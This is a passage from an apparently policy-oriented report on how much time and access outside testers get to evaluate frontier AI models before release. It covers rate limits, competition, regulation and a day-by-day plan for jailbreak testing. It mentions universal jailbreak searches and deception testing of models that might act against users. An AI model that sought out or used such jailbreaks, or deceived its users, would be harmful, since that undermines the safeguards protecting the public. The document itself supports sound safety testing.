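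*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie et al., 2026) similarly concludes that testers with one to three weeks can usually apply existing tools and find obvious weaknesses, but lack the time to design new methods or rerun failed tests. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had this problem with Claude Opus 4.6. It received one checkpoint on January 24 and another on January 26, ten days before the launch. Apollo expected the experiments it needed to take significant time to develop, and it gave no formal assessment.

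### What access adds to the time

According to Axios, researchers often share a single rate-limited connection with other testers and soon reach its cap. Raising the limit from 60 to 600 requests a minute would cut the time for the 540,000 runs to 15 hours.

Better access can also help testers learn more from each hour or request. OpenAI gave the four private teams testing GPT-5.6 a custom connection that behaved like the product, in addition to the inside view of the safeguards described earlier. Charnock and colleagues note that access to token probabilities can reduce the number of samples a test needs. The importance sampling described earlier, which needs still deeper access, used 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain sampling. Sending 100 requests 10,000 times each takes 11.6 days at 60 a minute, and a saving of that size would cut that to about a day.

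Developers decide who gets such access. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that companies give it voluntarily and that testers therefore "have to stay on their good side". He attributes short tests and limited connections to this dependence. METR (2026) had good access to GPT-5.6 Sol, including its raw reasoning and a "railfree" version. But it worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its public account. Readers therefore have reason to ask what METR could not publish, though these terms don't show that OpenAI changed any finding.

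Governments can lose access too. In September 2026 Anthropic declined to let AISI test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release (Ticong (2026), in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*). Later that month the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the UK testers until US officials had checked them. On October 12 the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that AISI would keep its early access after all (Stan (2026), in *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*). He was "very confident" about the latest models but cautious about how long the arrangement would last.

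Testing during training could relieve the pressure before launch. OpenAI said in September 2026 that it would allow this, but it named no partner and set no terms (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training*). OpenAI and Apollo have since disagreed over access in a four-month pilot. OpenAI says it is providing models, training records, monitoring information and staff support. Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, says the work covers only "one part of one model's training", and Apollo considers the limits too narrow for a credible assessment (EconoTimes, *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*). The pilot concerns models that might act against their users, but a jailbreak tester could face the same problem, and more time would not help a tester who cannot examine the relevant system.

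### Competition and the cost of waiting

A developer that tests for longer bears the cost of the delay and can lose customers to rivals that release in the meantime, while the public gets much of the benefit of the extra safety. In the following invented example, two companies each choose between a one-week test and a five-week test. The longer test is worth 3 units to a company because it avoids later trouble, but if only one company runs it, that company loses 5 units of sales to its rival.

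| | Rival tests for one week | Rival tests for five weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Company tests for one week | 0 | 5 |
| Company tests for five weeks | −2 | 3 |

The entries show what the company gains. The company gains more from the short test whatever its rival does, and the same is true for the rival. Both therefore choose the short test and gain 0, though each would gain 3 if both tested for five weeks.

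The result depends on the numbers. If a company that waited alone lost only 2 units of sales, the longer test would be its better choice whatever the rival did. Trouble after release can also cost more than a delay. Anthropic, for example, had to take Fable 5 off the market for almost three weeks, but it isn't clear a longer test would have prevented this, since testers had already spent thousands of hours on the model.

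Little time passes between major model releases from the two companies. The 2026 release dates below come from OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) and its later cards, Anthropic's *System Cards* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5, and Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76* for Fable 5.

| Model | Date | Days since the previous model listed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | April 23 | |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 9 | 47 |
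| Claude Sonnet 5 | June 30 | 21 |
| GPT-5.6 | July 9 | 9 |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 24 | 15 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 3 | 41 |

The average gap between releases is 27 days, which is shorter than the 27 working days in the schedule above. A company that added five weeks to a test could therefore expect at least one competing release in that time.

These dates are evidence of a fast market, but they don't show why any company tested for as long as it did. Companies develop several models at once, so the gap between two releases isn't the time available to test the second. The outside teams began work on GPT-5.6 on June 3 and continued while Anthropic released two models. The direct evidence on motive comes from the Financial Times report, whose sources said OpenAI wanted to keep pace with Meta, Google and xAI. OpenAI attributed its testing time to automation instead. Both explanations could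 be true, since a company under pressure has more reason to automate.

Companies sometimes accept delays. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic has postponed its next large training run until at least January 2027 and now waits 14 days before using newly trained frontier models for research. A rule that bound every company would remove the disadvantage of waiting alone. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes a legal minimum wait of 10 days, possibly rising to 90, before a developer can use a new model internally for anything but safety tests. This would give testers a fixed period, but a developer could still spend it on easy tests.

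### Whether testing can continue after release

Automation shortens the parts of a test that computers can do in parallel. OpenAI used the equivalent of over 700,000 hours on one Nvidia A100 chip to search for universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6. That would take about 29 days on 1,000 of these chips and about three days on 10,000. An outside tester limited to 60 requests a minute can't speed up a search by adding computers. The number of GPU-hours also doesn't show how much of the search space OpenAI covered, and AISI's experts still broke the safeguards.

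OpenAI reports using 200,000 GPU-hours for one measured portion of the automated search on GPT-6 Astra. This figure excludes the computing used by the attacking models, and OpenAI says its attackers have become more efficient, so the figure isn't evidence that OpenAI cut back on testing.

Automation can also replace some of the wait for data from real users. Before releasing GPT-5.6, OpenAI took past conversations with GPT-5.5, replaced the last reply in each with one from the new model, and measured how often the new replies broke its rules. When it checked the method on GPT-5.5, the simulated rates typically differed from the real ones by a factor of 1.2. The method can quickly forecast problems with ordinary use, but it can't show what attackers will try once they have the new model.

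Staged release lets testing continue while few people have access. At the US government's request, OpenAI first offered GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners on June 26, and its July 9 system card describes the models as broadly available. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, it continued to offer one model to the public and a less restricted one to vetted users. Both approaches limit the harm from a missed weakness if the developer can withdraw access or change the safeguards. A developer that publishes a model's weights can't withdraw or change the copies people have already downloaded.

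After a wide release, far more people attack the model than any private test could employ. Suppose a particular jailbreak takes 2,000 hours to find on average, and every hour has the same chance of success. Eight experts working for two weeks would have a 27% chance of finding it, and working for six weeks would raise that to 62%. A bounty that attracted 4,720 hours, as Anthropic's did in 2025, would have a 91% chance if its participants were equally skilled.

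The bounty finds more in this example, but people who would misuse the jailbreak may also be searching. If they do a tenth of the searching after release, there is a 10% chance that one of them finds it first. Running the bounty before release, with vetted participants, avoids that risk but delays the release. Ticong says of AISI's exclusion from early testing of Mythos 5.1 that a later review can still find problems, but too late for the developer to fix them before launch.

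Delay can also leave people less safe. OpenAI argues that GPT-5.6 is better at finding and fixing security flaws than at exploiting them in real attacks, so releasing it gives defenders a chance to repair their systems first. This is a fair argument against delaying everyone's access for long, but a weaker one against a staged release, in which defenders get early access while testing continues. Charnock and colleagues note that long tests also occupy the developer's staff, and that the model may change so much in 20 business days that the results no longer apply to the released version.

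### What the rules require

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives the clearest official figure on testing time. As miclchen quotes it, "at least 20 business days is appropriate for most systemic risks" and evaluation methods. The word "most" leaves room for shorter tests. The Code also calls for appropriate access to the model and information about it, but Charnock and colleagues point out that it doesn't define what is appropriate in practice. The Code applies to companies that sign it.

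Several of the periods in the earlier table are much shorter than 20 business days. This doesn't prove that a company broke the Code, because some of the tests came before the Code and other evaluators may have had longer. METR received its first checkpoint of GPT-5 exactly 20 business days before the release, although its evaluation lasted three weeks.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, mainly requires disclosure. Large developers must publish a safety framework and, when they release a new frontier model, summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. The law sets no minimum testing period and gives outside testers no right of access. A jailbreak that testers find before it causes harm would not normally count as a critical incident.

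The US government's testing arrangements depend on agreements with developers. OpenAI describes its agreements with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and with AISI as voluntary, and Stan reports that Google, Microsoft and xAI have agreed to reviews before release. These agreements have mattered more since the government restricted Fable 5. According to the Center for AI Safety, the Commerce Secretary wrote in a letter that Anthropic has agreed to work with the government on future releases and to report malicious activity. OpenAI complied with the request to stagger GPT-5.6's release but said such a process shouldn't become "the long-term default". Anthropic and OpenAI both want a repeatable procedure, which would also let testers plan around known dates.

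### What to test first

Testers with only a few days should start with weaknesses that could change the release decision and would take longest to fix. For most frontier models, these are universal jailbreaks in the most dangerous domains, tested on the product with its filters on. Davies's team took far longer to jailbreak a model on biological misuse than on other harms, so a quick success in another domain is little evidence of how well a model resists biological misuse. A brief check of each remaining domain is still worthwhile.

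Testers should run known jailbreaks early because they are quick to replay. OpenAI reran old ones on GPT-6 Astra and found no material regressions, but its search for new techniques found additional jailbreaks. Testers should therefore change the old attacks as well as repeat them. A small static sample is almost as quick. Running 50 randomly chosen attacks on each of 40 requests takes 33 minutes at 60 queries a minute.

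Experts should start on the first day, because their findings take longest to review and fix. The following plan assumes five working days and a developer who can adjust a filter within a day.

| Day | Testers | Developer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Record the version and settings, replay old jailbreaks, run the static sample, begin expert attacks on the gravest domain | Confirms that the test system matches the product |
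| 2 | Continue expert attacks and review findings as they arrive | Reproduces each jailbreak |
| 3 | Finish the main search and check the other domains briefly | Chooses which weaknesses to fix |
| 4 | Check the grader's verdicts and prepare new requests | Fixes the weaknesses and freezes the version |
| 5 | Attack the fixed version with old, altered and new attacks | Changes nothing |

The fifth day is the easiest to lose when earlier work runs late, and it is the only one spent testing the version that customers will get. If the developer changes the safeguards again afterwards, the testers should ask for another day or state in their report that they did not test the released version.
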